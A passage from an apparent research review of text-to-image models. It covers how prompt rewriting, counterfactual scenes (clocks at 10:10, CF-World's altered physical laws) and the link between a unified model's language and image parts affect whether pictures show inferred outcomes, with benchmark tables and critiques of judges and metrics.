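In T2I-CoReBench, models also struggled to show the visible results of actions, even with rewritten prompts. Its behavioural prompts describe a starting scene and what someone does, such as squeezing a ripe tomato in a fist, which makes the juice burst out. With rewriting, Qwen-Image scored 59.6 on these prompts and GPT-Image scored 71.0. Both scored about 85 on logic puzzles, where the rewriter can state the solution. The behavioural prompts have around eight outcomes each, which may explain why Qwen-Image did worse on them than the weaker Stable Diffusion 3 Medium did on R2I-Bench's causal prompts. The two benchmarks also use different judges and scoring rules.

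The score after rewriting tends to underestimate how well a model can draw, because the rewriter and the judge also make mistakes. Outside WISE, the rewriter has to work out the answer itself and may get it wrong. It can also make a good prompt worse. Seedream 4.0, a closed model from ByteDance, dropped from 94.1 to 87.1 on the text-heavy designs in T2I-ReasonBench when given prompts rewritten by GPT-4o.

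### Better inference or more familiar wording

A rewritten prompt may also help because it is often longer than the original and closer in style to a training caption. Any improvement may therefore come from the familiar wording rather than from stating the outcome.

Length alone is unlikely to explain the gains on WISE, because many of its rewritten prompts are shorter than the originals. One of the examples given to the rewriter turns "A famous flower that symbolizes wealth in China" into "Peony". A shorter prompt can still be more familiar to the model, since the word "peony" probably appears with pictures of peonies far more often than the longer description does.

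Rewriting helps less with prompts that leave little to infer, which suggests that it doesn't work mainly by making the wording more familiar. More familiar wording should help all kinds of prompt about equally. In R2I-Bench, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium gained 0.58 on causal prompts but only 0.13 on prompts about numbers and 0.11 on composition. In T2I-ReasonBench, the eight diffusion models gained an average of 27.5 points on idioms but only 5.2 on text-heavy designs, which have no single hidden answer. Some of these differences could have other causes, since a model that can't count won't benefit much from better wording.

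Sun and colleagues score what the model has to infer separately from the details that the original prompt already states. Better wording could improve both scores, but supplying a missing inference should mainly improve the first. The table shows averages across the eight diffusion models. Because the stated details started with higher scores and had less room to improve, the last column shows how much of the gap to a perfect score rewriting the prompt closed.

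| Part of the picture | Before | After | Distance closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science, inferred | 49.0 | 65.4 | 32% |
| Science, stated details | 74.3 | 78.5 | 16% |
| People, places and things, inferred | 40.8 | 75.3 | 58% |
| People, places and things, stated details | 70.4 | 84.1 | 46% |

For the science prompts, the inferred elements improved about twice as much as the stated details, relative to how much each could improve. The difference is much smaller for the prompts about people, places and things. The form of the prompt therefore probably accounts for part of the gain, but it is hard to say how much. The stated details may have improved because a rewriter described them more fully, but some of that improvement may also come from the inference, since naming the right city can make the rest of the scene easier to draw.

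*UReason* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that form matters. It tested eight open unified models that write out their reasoning before drawing. The models often drew better from the final refined prompt alone than from the prompt and the reasoning together. Both inputs contained the outcome, so a failure to work it out can't explain the difference. The extra text seems to have interfered with the drawing.

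None of these results fully separates inference from wording. A cleaner test would vary them independently, with four versions of each prompt of equal length:

| | Outcome left out | Outcome stated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlike a caption | Produce galvanised steel upon which moisture has lately begun its corrosive work. | Produce galvanised steel upon which moisture lately left patches of white powder. |
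| Like a caption | Close-up photo of galvanised steel in the early stages of moisture corrosion. | Close-up photo of damp galvanised steel with scattered patches of white powder. |

The same image model would generate several images from each of the four versions, and people would check the images against the target state without seeing the prompts. If the model fails because it doesn't infer the outcome, the versions that state the outcome should do better in both styles. If it fails because the wording is unfamiliar, the caption-style versions should do better whether or not they state the outcome. Both could be true, and stating the outcome might help more in one style than in the other.

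Researchers would also need to measure how familiar each prompt is to the generator. If the generator's training data is public, they could train a small language model on the captions and measure how well it predicts each version of a prompt. They would have to check that the caption-style versions don't reveal the outcome.

R2I-Bench has much of the material for a simpler version. Each prompt comes with a reference caption that describes the correct picture, and prompts and captions average nearly the same length (21.7 and 23.4). Using those captions would remove most of the difference in length, but not the difference in style.

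## Prompts that contradict what training images show

Even an explicit prompt can fail when it asks for something that few or no training images show, such as a waterfall flowing upward or square wheels.

### The full wine glass and the horse on the astronaut

The best-known example is a wine glass filled to the brim. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Why Can’t ChatGPT*, users discussed why the company's DALL-E model couldn't draw one. By March 2025, the web article *i asked chatgpt for full glass of wine* (2025) could treat both the failure and its usual explanation as common knowledge. The explanation is that photographs show glasses of red wine about half full. OpenAI's updated image generator apparently fixed the problem around then. The article suggests that the new model may go beyond its training images, or that OpenAI may have trained it on pictures of full glasses. Outsiders can't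 tell which. Success on a famous example is therefore weak evidence that a model can go beyond its training images, because developers have a motive to fix that particular example.

The prompt for a horse riding an astronaut dates from May 2022, shortly after Google announced its Imagen model. Imagen drew the astronaut riding the horse, but when asked for a horse on the shoulders of an astronaut, it got the picture right almost every time. In *Horse rides astronaut*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded that Imagen could draw the scene but didn't connect the words to the picture correctly. He later retested the prompt with Google's Gemini in *It's like déjà vu all over again*, and needed several attempts before one of three pictures was correct. He was still sceptical in *Image generation*, a follow-up from 2025. Neither the glass prompt nor the horse prompt seems to have been systematically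 retested on 2026 models.

Less famous prompts of this kind have become much easier. Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, gave ChatGPT three chances at each of 17 unusual prompts. In November 2024, ChatGPT failed 11 of them. In July 2025, it failed four of those 11, plus one new prompt. It could now draw a violin without a bridge and a rabbit with four ears, but when asked for an airplane with eagle's wings, it still drew the ordinary wings as well.

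### Clocks that show ten past ten

Clocks in AI-generated images tend to show 10:10. Analytics India Magazine reported this in DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1 in 2024. According to Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?*, many clock pictures online show that time because advertisers favour it, since the hands leave the brand name visible and perhaps because they resemble a smile.

Many current models still fail. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested 52 models in October 2026, 20 of them current. Each picture had to contain three clocks, showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The prompt gave the times in digits, described the position of each hand in words, or combined that description with a drawing of the three dials. Two AI readers that weren't given the requested times read every clock and agreed on 96% of them. The table gives the results for the current models.

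| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No time given | – | 69% |
| Time in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Hands described in words | 30% | 18% |
| Words plus a drawing (18 models) | 75% | 2% |

When the prompt gave the time in digits, three models (GPT 2.5 Flare, GPT 2.5 Sunburst and Seedream 5 Pro) got all nine of their pictures right, and 11 models got none right. Flux.2 Max, Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5 set every clock to 10:10, regardless of the time in the prompt.

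When a prompt gives the time in digits, the model has to work out where the clock hands go, whereas a description in words states their positions. Stating the outcome helped a great deal for many implicit prompts, but describing the hand positions made no measurable difference (a change of −4 points, with a 95% interval from −10 to +1). One reason may be that hardly any captions contain a phrase like "seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3". MAI Image 2.5 went from no correct pictures to nine out of nine with the drawing, so it can draw those hand positions when it gets them in another form. Some models also copied the drawing's plain dials, which may be easier to draw or to read, so the hand angles may not account for all of the drawing's advantage.

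Adding the missing images to the training data is not always enough. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,406 clock images that covered 712 of the 720 minutes on a 12-hour dial, without over-representing 10:10. When the model received the time only as text, fewer than 1% of the clocks it generated had both hands within 6° of the correct position, no better than before fine-tuning.

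They then gave the model the hand angles directly. A small network turned the sine and cosine of each angle into vectors that replaced words in the prompt. Accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on who or what read the clocks. Part of that gain came from extra training that matched each vector to the region of the picture it should affect. Without that training, accuracy was about 10%, still more than ten times the text-only result.

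So varied pictures were not enough for this model, because the text didn't give it a usable description of the angles. More extensive retraining might have worked better, since Güzelant and colleagues trained only a small add-on to the image network and left the text encoder unchanged. The GPT 2.5 models manage with text alone.

### CF-World's three levels

*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, June 2026) introduced CF-World, a benchmark that tests many learned priors rather than the single one that clocks test. The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which learns to expect food whenever the farmer comes, until the day the farmer comes to kill it.

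CF-World has 1,092 scenarios (1,091 by the count in the paper's main text) from physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology. Each alters a law that pupils learn in middle school, so that failures are unlikely to come from a lack of specialist knowledge. Every scenario has three prompts about the same scene. One scenario changes the surface tension of water:

| Level | What the prompt contains | Target state |
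| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | A person wading in a swimming pool | Legs in the water |
| Altered, outcome stated | Infinitely strong surface tension, the person at the pool, and the result | Person on top of the water |
| Altered, outcome unstated | Infinitely strong surface tension and the person at the pool | Person on top of the water |

The second level of the table changes the picture to one that contradicts the model's training images, but the prompt still says what to draw. The drop in performance from the first level to the second therefore measures how much trouble the model has drawing against its learned prior. The third level keeps the same target state and removes only the statement of the outcome, so the drop from the second level to the third measures how much trouble the model has inferring that outcome. This is the reverse of the prompt-rewriting experiments, which add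 the outcome to the prompt.

The second and third levels make a cleaner comparison than the first and second. From the first level to the second, the prompt also gets longer and adds an invented law, and the altered picture may be harder to draw for reasons unrelated to rarity.

A model judge gives each picture three scores $s_i$ between 0 and 1: for image quality, for the key feature that the altered law should produce, and for whether the rest of the scene fits. The overall score is their weighted average:

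$$S = \frac{w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3}{w_1 + w_2 + w_3}$$

The weights are 1 to 3 for quality, 12 to 16 for the key feature and 7 to 9 for the rest of the scene. If a model is given an altered prompt but draws a flawless picture of the ordinary scene, the picture should therefore score between 0.04 and 0.14.

### How much each step costs

Lei and colleagues tested 14 models with two judges, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-VL. The table shows some of the scores Gemini-3-Pro gave. Bagel-CoT writes out its reasoning first, like Bagel-Think in UmniBench. I added the last two columns, which show how much of the score remains after each step.

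| Model | Ordinary | Outcome stated | Outcome unstated | Kept at first step | Kept at second step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bagel | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 40% | 52% |
| Bagel-CoT | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 51% | 62% |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 58% | 60% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 82% | 76% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 82% | 88% |

GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana Pro are about equally good at drawing scenes that contradict what they learned in training, but Nano Banana Pro's score drops less when it has to infer the outcome. Bagel's final score of 0.15 is close to what a model would get by always drawing the ordinary scene.

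The open models' scores drop most between ordinary scenes and prompts that state the outcome. Lei and colleagues ran each of the ten models five times with the Qwen judge, and the average scores were 0.81 for ordinary scenes, 0.35 with the outcome stated and 0.22 with it unstated. Scores varied little between runs of the same model, with a standard deviation of at most 0.015 when the outcome was unstated.

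These results don't fit the version of the missing-data argument in which models fail because they lack reasoning examples. Open models lose more than half of their score even though the prompt still includes the outcome. Most of that loss must come from unfamiliar pictures, unfamiliar wording or both.

The benchmark has two summary measures of its own. The Prior Resistance Rate divides the average score with the outcome stated by the square root of the ordinary score. The Reasoning Retention Rate does the same one level down:

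$$\text{PRR} = \frac{S_2}{\sqrt{S_1}}, \qquad \text{RRR} = \frac{S_3}{\sqrt{S_2}}$$

$S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are a model's average scores on the three levels. The square root keeps a model that scores low on every level from getting a high RRR, but it also makes RRR depend on drawing ability when it should measure inference. A model that scores 0.30 on both altered levels does no worse when it has to infer the outcome, yet its RRR is only 0.55. The plain ratio is better for separating inference from drawing.

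Written reasoning helped Bagel even when the prompt stated the outcome and left nothing to infer. In the repeated runs, Bagel-CoT scored 0.435 against Bagel's 0.295 with the outcome stated, and 0.285 against 0.172 at the hardest level, where it was unstated. Bagel kept 58% of its score when the outcome was unstated, and Bagel-CoT would have scored 0.25 if it had kept the same share. Roughly 70% of its gain at the hardest level therefore reflects better pictures of stated outcomes. Perhaps the written reasoning restates the scene in words that the image-generating part of the model handles better.

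Lei and colleagues also suggest that being better at drawing the ordinary world can make a model worse at drawing altered ones. In their example, Qwen-Image scores higher than FLUX.2-dev on ordinary scenes (0.84 to 0.82) but lower when the law changes and the prompt states the outcome (0.34 to 0.43). The other results don't support this as a general rule. Bagel-CoT has the best score among open models on both kinds of prompt, and the closed models beat all the open ones on both.

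### Symbolic rules, rare pairs and descriptions in place of nouns

To find out why the open models fail, Lei and colleagues ran three further tests. In one, models had to apply 33 rules to simple symbols instead of realistic scenes. Each rule had one or two ordinary versions and four or five altered ones, such as gravity that pulls left, right or upward. Another test required almost no reasoning about rules and used 113 pairs of things that rarely occur together, each matched with a common pair. The last test kept the altered law and the stated outcome but replaced the noun for the target object or attribute with a description.

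| Model | Ordinary rules | Altered rules | Common pairs | Rare pairs | Gain from descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Bagel | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Z-image | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
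| Average of all ten | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.04 |

Several models scored almost the same on ordinary and altered rules. The two scores differ by 0.01 or less for SANA 1.5, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image, and by 0.02 for Show-o2, which is not in the table. These models have trouble following rules in general, and changing the rule adds little to that difficulty.

The same ten models average 0.81 on ordinary scenes in the main benchmark, but their low scores on ordinary rules suggest that this average may not reflect an ability to apply those rules. A model can draw a falling apple correctly by reproducing what photographs of apples show, without applying any rule about gravity. With plain symbols, it has fewer familiar pictures to reproduce. Missing data may still contribute to the low scores, because pictures of abstract symbols obeying physical laws are probably rare in training sets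 too.

Lei and colleagues conclude that failure to handle rules is the main bottleneck, well ahead of failure to recombine familiar things. They report that models keep over 81% of their ordinary score on rare pairs, while rule scores "collapse to 0.37" of their ordinary value. The 0.37 figure comes from Janus-Pro-7B alone, whose score fell from 0.19 to 0.07. The median model keeps about 88% of its ordinary score whether the prompt alters a rule or pairs unusual things. The large difference between the two tests is in how well models score on the ordinary prompts.

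Rare pairs lower the models' scores by 0.12 on average, while the first step of the main benchmark lowers them by 0.46. The two tests have different scoring rules, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the large difference suggests that unusual combinations of objects are only part of what makes the altered scenes hard. Earlier experiments with simple shapes likewise found that models can learn new combinations of familiar features fairly well.

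Replacing nouns with descriptions yields only small gains. The replacement is meant to stop a word such as "ice" from triggering the usual look of ice. All ten models improved, so the effect is probably real, but five of them gained only 0.01 or 0.02, about as much as scores on this level vary between runs. The figures hardly support Lei and colleagues' view that the gains are a sign that diffusion models and unified models fail in different ways, since the unified model Show-o2 gained 0.06 and the diffusion model Qwen-Image gained 0.02.

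None of the three tests uses prompts that describe only the outcome, without the invented law, such as "a person standing on the surface of a swimming pool". Such a test would show whether most of the first drop comes from the outcome itself or from the wording of the law. A sharp rise in scores would mean that the law was confusing the models, while scores that stayed low would make the learned prior the likelier cause.

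### How far to trust the scores

When a model's picture of the ordinary scene scores below 0.5, Lei and colleagues set both altered-scene scores for that scenario to zero. They reason that if a model can't draw the ordinary scene, success on the altered one may be luck. They chose 0.5 because it best matched people's judgments of whether the main subjects of 150 pictures were recognisable (94% agreement).

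The rule penalises weak models twice and makes the first drop look larger than it is. It can also discard correct pictures. For example, one low-scoring ordinary picture showed a droplet hanging in mid-air, which might be correct in a world with altered gravity.

Still, the rule can't explain most of the drop. Bagel averaged 0.80 on ordinary scenes with the Qwen judge, so fewer than 40% of those pictures can have scored below 0.5. Even if the rule zeroed 40% of Bagel's scenarios, and those would otherwise have scored like the rest, its score with the outcome stated would be 0.48 without the rule instead of 0.29, still far below 0.80. The rule barely affects the second step, because it zeroes the same scenarios on both altered levels.

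Gemini-3-Pro drafted the benchmark's prompts, wrote the scoring questions and judged the images. People filtered the draft prompts. The top scorer, Nano Banana Pro, belongs to the same model family. Any bias in the judging seems slight, since Nano Banana Pro leads GPT-Image-1.5 on the hardest level by 0.11 with the Gemini judge and by 0.09 with the Qwen judge. But comparing two judges doesn't show whether prompts that Gemini wrote are easier for a related image model.

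To check the judges, Lei and colleagues had two people score 1,000 pictures, half from Nano Banana Pro and half from FLUX.2-dev. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The two people agreed with each other at 0.85. The judges agreed less well with the people's average:

| Pictures | Gemini-3-Pro | Qwen3-VL |
| --- | --- | --- |
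| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Outcome stated | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Outcome unstated | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| All from Nano Banana Pro | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| All from FLUX.2-dev | 0.58 | 0.75 |

Both judges agree less with people on altered scenes, although for Gemini the difference is large only when the prompt states the outcome. Scores on those prompts determine how well a model appears to resist the learned prior, and the two judges score the strongest models differently on them. Nano Banana Pro's score drops by 0.17 at the first step with the Gemini judge and by 0.28 with the Qwen judge.

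The judges can make mistakes in both directions. In early tests, Qwen3-VL sometimes gave high scores to pictures that still showed the ordinary scene, so Lei and colleagues gave it stricter instructions than they gave Gemini. A judge can also miss an oddity that is there. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that counted two legs on a three-legged peacock. Showing the largest Qwen3-VL model 16 example pictures with correct answers raised its accuracy by 27.2 points on counterfactual pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. One of CF-World's judges is a Qwen3-VL model of the same size, so it may score some correct altered pictures too low. Showing it examples first might help.

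### Which counterfactual pictures people rejected

Wang and colleagues also provide evidence from human judges rather than a model. To make counterfactual pictures for their own tests, they had Google's Gemini models edit ordinary ones. Two people then answered a question about each picture, such as how many legs the animal had, without knowing the intended answer. A picture passed only if both people gave the intended answer and approved its quality. Of 936 candidates, 426 (46%) failed.

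| What the edit changed | Candidates | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 10% |
| Colour of an animal | 135 | 11% |
| Direction an object faces | 158 | 49% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 208 | 62% |
| Number of an animal's legs | 302 | 64% |

Edits to colour and shape failed far less often than edits to the number of legs, even though a pink frog or a diamond-shaped stop sign is hardly more common in photographs than a five-legged dog. Rarity can't explain that difference, so the kind of change matters too. In Jeong and colleagues' experiments with simple objects, colour was also easier than position.

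Some of these failures have little to do with a bias toward familiar scenes. People also rejected pictures for blur, visible editing marks and ambiguity, such as legs they couldn't tell apart or a person in three-quarter view. Wang and colleagues give rejection rates only for the counterfactual pictures, so these can't be compared with a rate for ordinary ones. Turning a chair to face left might have failed nearly as often as turning it to face the ceiling.

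## Whether a model's own knowledge and reasoning reach the picture

Some image models draw the wrong picture even though they can give the right answer in words. Bagel, for example, described the science scenes in T2I-ReasonBench better than it drew them. This suggests that missing training data may not be the cause. The model may have the knowledge the picture requires and be able to draw the scene, but fail to pass that knowledge to the part that generates the image.

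### Where the answer can get lost

Suppose a user asks for "the same number of erasers as calculated by 3 − 2". Something has to compute the answer, 1, and the image network has to receive it and draw one eraser.

Language models usually solve problems by writing, and each word they write becomes input for the next, so they can use the result of one step in the following step. A language model used only as a text encoder processes the prompt once, without writing anything, and passes the resulting vectors to the image network. If the prompt contains "3 − 2", the vectors represent those symbols but may not contain the answer, 1, even if the same model would answer correctly in a chat.

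Even if the vectors contain the answer, the image network may not have learned to use it. Some designs pass the language part's output through a small connector, which may drop details. In others, the image network has access to long written reasoning, and the rest of that text can weaken the effect of the right answer. The network can also receive a clear answer and still draw it badly.

Let $k$ be the chance that the language part works out the answer, $t$ the chance that the answer then reaches the image network in a usable form, and $d$ the chance that the network draws it correctly. Ignoring lucky guesses, the chance of a correct picture is

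$$a = k\,t\,d$$

The prompt-rewriting experiments measured $k$ and $t$ together, because a rewritten prompt makes up for a failure of either. If $t$ is low, a model needs a better link between its parts, and more knowledge would not help much.

### Recognising a thing and drawing it from a description

*GIR-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models have knowledge that they don't use. It describes 300 animals, plants and places without naming them. The Charging Bull, for example, is described as a sculpture that Arturo Di Modica cast in 1989 and that now stands beside New York's main stock exchange. Models had to draw each thing from its description and answer questions about real photographs of it.

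The open unified models answered between 87% and 97% of the questions about photographs correctly. Their images scored 0.20 to 0.34 for similarity to reference photographs, while the best model, GPT-Image-1, scored 0.69. The accuracy and similarity scores are not comparable, because even two good photographs of the same bull would score below 1 for similarity. The questions also test recognition, and a model that recognises the bull in a photograph may be unable to name it from the sculptor and the date.

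*Unison* matches its tests of understanding and generation more closely. A model answers questions about a picture and then draws a new one from the matching caption, and a judge answers the same questions about the drawing. A model that counts six people in a picture of five and then draws six gets no credit for consistency.

GIR-Bench's more informative comparison uses two prompts for the same thing, one that names it ("a photo of" plus the name) and one that describes it. All the models drew better from the name. They could therefore draw many of these things but had trouble getting from the description to the name. Like prompt rewriting, this comparison doesn't separate $k$ from $t$.

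In one case, a prompt described a famous quotation without giving its words. Bagel correctly identified it in its written reasoning as "I Have a Dream" and wrote an explicit prompt containing the words, but the picture it then drew did not show them. When Li, Li and colleagues gave Bagel only that explicit prompt, the words appeared in the picture.

GIR-Bench suggests that part of the problem is the connector between a model's language and image parts, which compresses a rich answer into a few vectors. It also suggests that training data pair finished pictures with final descriptions and leave out the steps in between, such as the reasoning and a rough picture that is then improved. GIR-Bench tested neither idea directly, and Bagel fits neither explanation well. It has no narrow connector, and it was trained on trillions of tokens of mixed text and images, although few of them may have shown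 reasoning steps.

### Invented codes and invented people

A model may succeed on real landmarks because it saw a matching caption in training. Niu, Jin and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* by inventing their prompts. Their 300 arithmetic prompts, including the one about erasers, all have answers below seven so that drawing the right number is not too hard. Another 600 prompts use made-up codes. In one, A stands for 1, 1 stands for a cat, and the model must draw the animal that A represents. The code prompts come in pairs with the same rules but different answers, and a model scores only if it draws both answers correctly.

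| Model | Easiest arithmetic | Hardest arithmetic | Easiest codes | Hardest codes | Average of all six levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 4% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Blip3o | 3% | 2% | 3% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 13% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Bagel | 7% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Bagel with written reasoning | 60% | 23% | 75% | 46% | 50.8% |

The models score lower on codes than they would by guessing. A model that picked one of the two possible objects at random for each prompt would get both pictures right in a quarter of the pairs. Scores near zero suggest that the models draw the same thing for both prompts, or something else entirely, and that the question at the end of the prompt hardly affects the picture.

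Niu, Jin and colleagues conclude that the image part maps single words to pictures without following the logic that connects them. But the low scores don't show that the language part had the answer. Bagel did well only when it could write out its steps, and a single pass through the prompt may be too short to solve the problem. In terms of the formula, either $k$ or $t$ could be close to zero. Asking the language part for a one-word answer, with no written steps, would help show which.

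In another test, which needs no calculation, the researchers taught the language part of each model about fictional people, such as Kaelorix, a blond boy whose favourite fruit is strawberries. They checked in text that the model had learned these facts, then asked for pictures of things like Kaelorix's favourite fruit. Blip3o drew 16% of the pictures correctly, Qwen-Image 8%, Bagel 6% and Janus-Pro 4%. With written reasoning, Bagel reached 44%.

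Most of Bagel's gain came from prompts that gave the person's name, where its score rose from 10% to 63%. When the prompt gave the person's traits and asked for a portrait, its score reached only 15%. Language models have a similar weakness in plain text, where a model that has learned "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B.

*Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) found the same kind of gap on a larger scale, with edited facts about 2,971 subjects. After an edit, models gave the new fact in text up to about 92% of the time, but the best score for direct image generation was 18.5%. Using reasoning to activate the edited fact before drawing raised scores by up to 18.6 points. The edited representations aligned only partly with the pathway that feeds the image generator, so an edit strong enough to change the text could be too weak to change the picture.

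These two experiments are better evidence than the arithmetic that the link between the language side and the image side is weak, because the models demonstrably had the facts. But the experiments may make the link look weaker than it is, because both changed the language side's knowledge after the image side had learned to work with it. An older fact, such as that people give carnations on Mother's Day, may carry over to the image more easily.

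### When written reasoning gets in the way

Written reasoning helped Bagel in these experiments, but Yang and colleagues found with UReason that the extra text can also interfere with drawing the image. UReason's 2,000 prompts require models to follow computer code, do arithmetic, arrange objects, track changing attributes or work out what text should appear in the image. In one prompt, a street vendor is about to put sour cream on a taco when the customer shouts "No dairy!", so the correct image has no sour cream.

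Each model generated images under three conditions. In the first, it worked directly from the prompt. In the second, it wrote out its reasoning, ending in a refined prompt, and then used all of that text. In the third, it used only the refined prompt. The table shows results on 500 of the prompts for the five models whose reasoning Yang and colleagues also checked.

| Model | Reasoning correct | Direct | With all the reasoning | Refined prompt alone |
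| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bagel | 93.4% | 6.6% | 17.8% | 62.6% |
| SRUM | 91.6% | 6.2% | 16.6% | 59.8% |
| ThinkMorph | 87.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% | 51.4% |
| UniCoT | 86.4% | 8.2% | 22.0% | 48.6% |
| Bagel-Zebra-CoT | 85.8% | 6.2% | 14.4% | 51.8% |

Each part of the formula can be estimated for Bagel from these figures. Its reasoning was correct 93.4% of the time, which gives $k$. It drew 69.6% of the pictures correctly from refined prompts that were written from the known answers and checked by people, which gives $d$. If nothing were lost between reasoning and drawing, Bagel should draw about 65% of the pictures correctly. It came close with its own refined prompt alone (62.6%), but drew only 17.8% correctly with the reasoning included. This puts $t$ at about 0.27, so nearly three quarters of the pictures Bagel could otherwise have got right were lost at the link.

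The length of the text explains little of the drop in score. Repeating the refined prompt eight times, which made the text longer than a typical reasoning trace, lowered Bagel's score only from 62.6% to 56.6%. When Yang and colleagues put Bagel's original thoughts in front of the same refined prompt, the score fell to 21.0%, and with thoughts from an unrelated prompt it fell to 16.4%. The drop therefore comes mostly from content other than the refined prompt. In the taco case, the reasoning correctly ruled out the cream, but the picture still showed it, and the word "cream" in the reasoning was strongly connected to the area where it appeared.

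Measurements of attention, the weight the model gives each word when generating the picture, fit this account. Each word of Bagel's earlier thoughts received about half as much weight as a word of the refined prompt. But the thoughts were roughly three times as long, so they received more weight in total. Attention weights alone don't prove influence, so the test with unrelated thoughts is stronger evidence.

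The effect is clearest in lettering. Bagel's accuracy on the text prompts rose only from 9% to 11% with written reasoning, but reached 86% with the refined prompt alone. Similarly, on GIR-Bench, written reasoning raised Bagel's score on number puzzles from 0.06 to 0.25 but lowered its lettering score from 0.16 to 0.12.

UReason probably overstates the loss for ordinary prompts, because many of its prompts mention things that the picture must not show. The Mother's Day prompt mentions no such thing, unlike the prompt with the sour cream. For some models, weak drawing is also a bigger problem than the link between reasoning and drawing. UniMoE2 drew only 14.4% of the pictures correctly from its refined prompts, so even a perfect link would not have raised its score far above that unless the prompts improved too.

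Bagel's own refined prompts worked about as well as prompts rewritten by Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model. Evidently, Bagel can work out the answer to most of these prompts on its own.

### Facts that models learned only from pictures

Knowledge can also fail to transfer in the other direction, from images to text. In *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught models 350 invented facts through pictures alone. One fact was that a player called Arvenbrock wears the number 10. The training prompts asked for Arvenbrock's jersey without giving the number, which appeared only in the pictures. In a test named Knowledge Transfer Probing, the researchers then asked the models for the fact in text, without any picture.

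| Model | Drawn correctly | Stated correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BAGEL | 31.43% | 8.86% |
| GLM-Omni | 54.00% | 14.57% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.14% | 20.00% |
| Random guessing | – | 15.96% |

Only SenseNova-U1 did better than guessing, and only by four points. It drew 88% of the jersey numbers correctly but stated none of them. It drew 98% of the badge shapes correctly and named 20%, the score expected from guessing among the five shapes.

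Part of the gap comes from the design of the test. Li, Hong and colleagues reused prompts from the training set for the drawing test, whereas the questions about the target facts were new to the models. They trained the models on 10,000 unrelated questions to get them used to the format, but the drawing test was still closer to the models' training.

In a follow-up, the researchers taught models the answers for half of the entities and tested them on the other half. After training on plain questions and answers, SenseNova-U1's average rose to 28% and GLM-Omni's fell to 13%. When they added examples in which the model draws a picture partway through its answer, GLM-Omni's average rose to 27%. When they kept those examples but no longer trained the model to produce the pictures, its average dropped to 14%. The original scores cover all 350 facts, while these cover only the held-out half, so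 small changes may not mean much.

Letting these models draw before answering helped further. GLM-Omni's average rose from 27% to 41%, and its score on jersey numbers rose from 0% to 36%. Written reasoning had a similar effect on Bagel. In both cases, the model first produces the fact in the form it learned it in, and can then use that output to produce the other form.

Knowledge Transfer Probing shows that combining two abilities in one model doesn't automatically make what it learns through one available to the other. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) supports this. Across more than 30 models, it found that unified models generally did worse on standard understanding tasks than the vision-language models they came from. But neither result shows that a model's verbal knowledge fails to reach its pictures. Training on pictures teaches a model to turn a name into an image and never requires a verbal answer.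 When the model generates an image, however, the image part always works from the language part's output, so verbal knowledge can at least be passed on. Only direct tests of this transfer, such as the ones with Kaelorix and the edited facts, can show that it works badly.

### The dispute about two-way coupling

The scores Liu and colleagues report give little support to their claim that models reason better when information flows both ways between the language and image parts. On counterfactual prompts, Bagel, their example of two-way flow, scored 62.95, and UniPic2, their example of one-way flow, scored 60.32. On interaction prompts, UniPic2 scored 79.37 and Bagel 76.47. UniPic2 also scored about 15 points higher on counterfactual prompts than OneCAT, in which a single network handles both text and images.

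It is unclear why a return flow of information from the unfinished picture would help with these prompts. To draw a sunken marble, the image part needs the conclusion that glass sinks, and a one-way connection can deliver that. The return flow might help a model notice mistakes, but that is a different ability from working out what to draw.

Lei and colleagues come close to the opposite view, suggesting that a much larger text encoder may currently help more than a unified design. In CF-World, FLUX.2-dev, a diffusion model with a separate text encoder, scored higher than the unified models OmniGen2, Show-o2 and Janus-Pro. The next table gives the scores from the Gemini judge, and its last column shows how much of the score remained when the prompt did not state the outcome.

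| Model | Ordinary scene | Outcome stated | Outcome unstated | Kept without the statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 60% |
| OmniGen2 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 62% |
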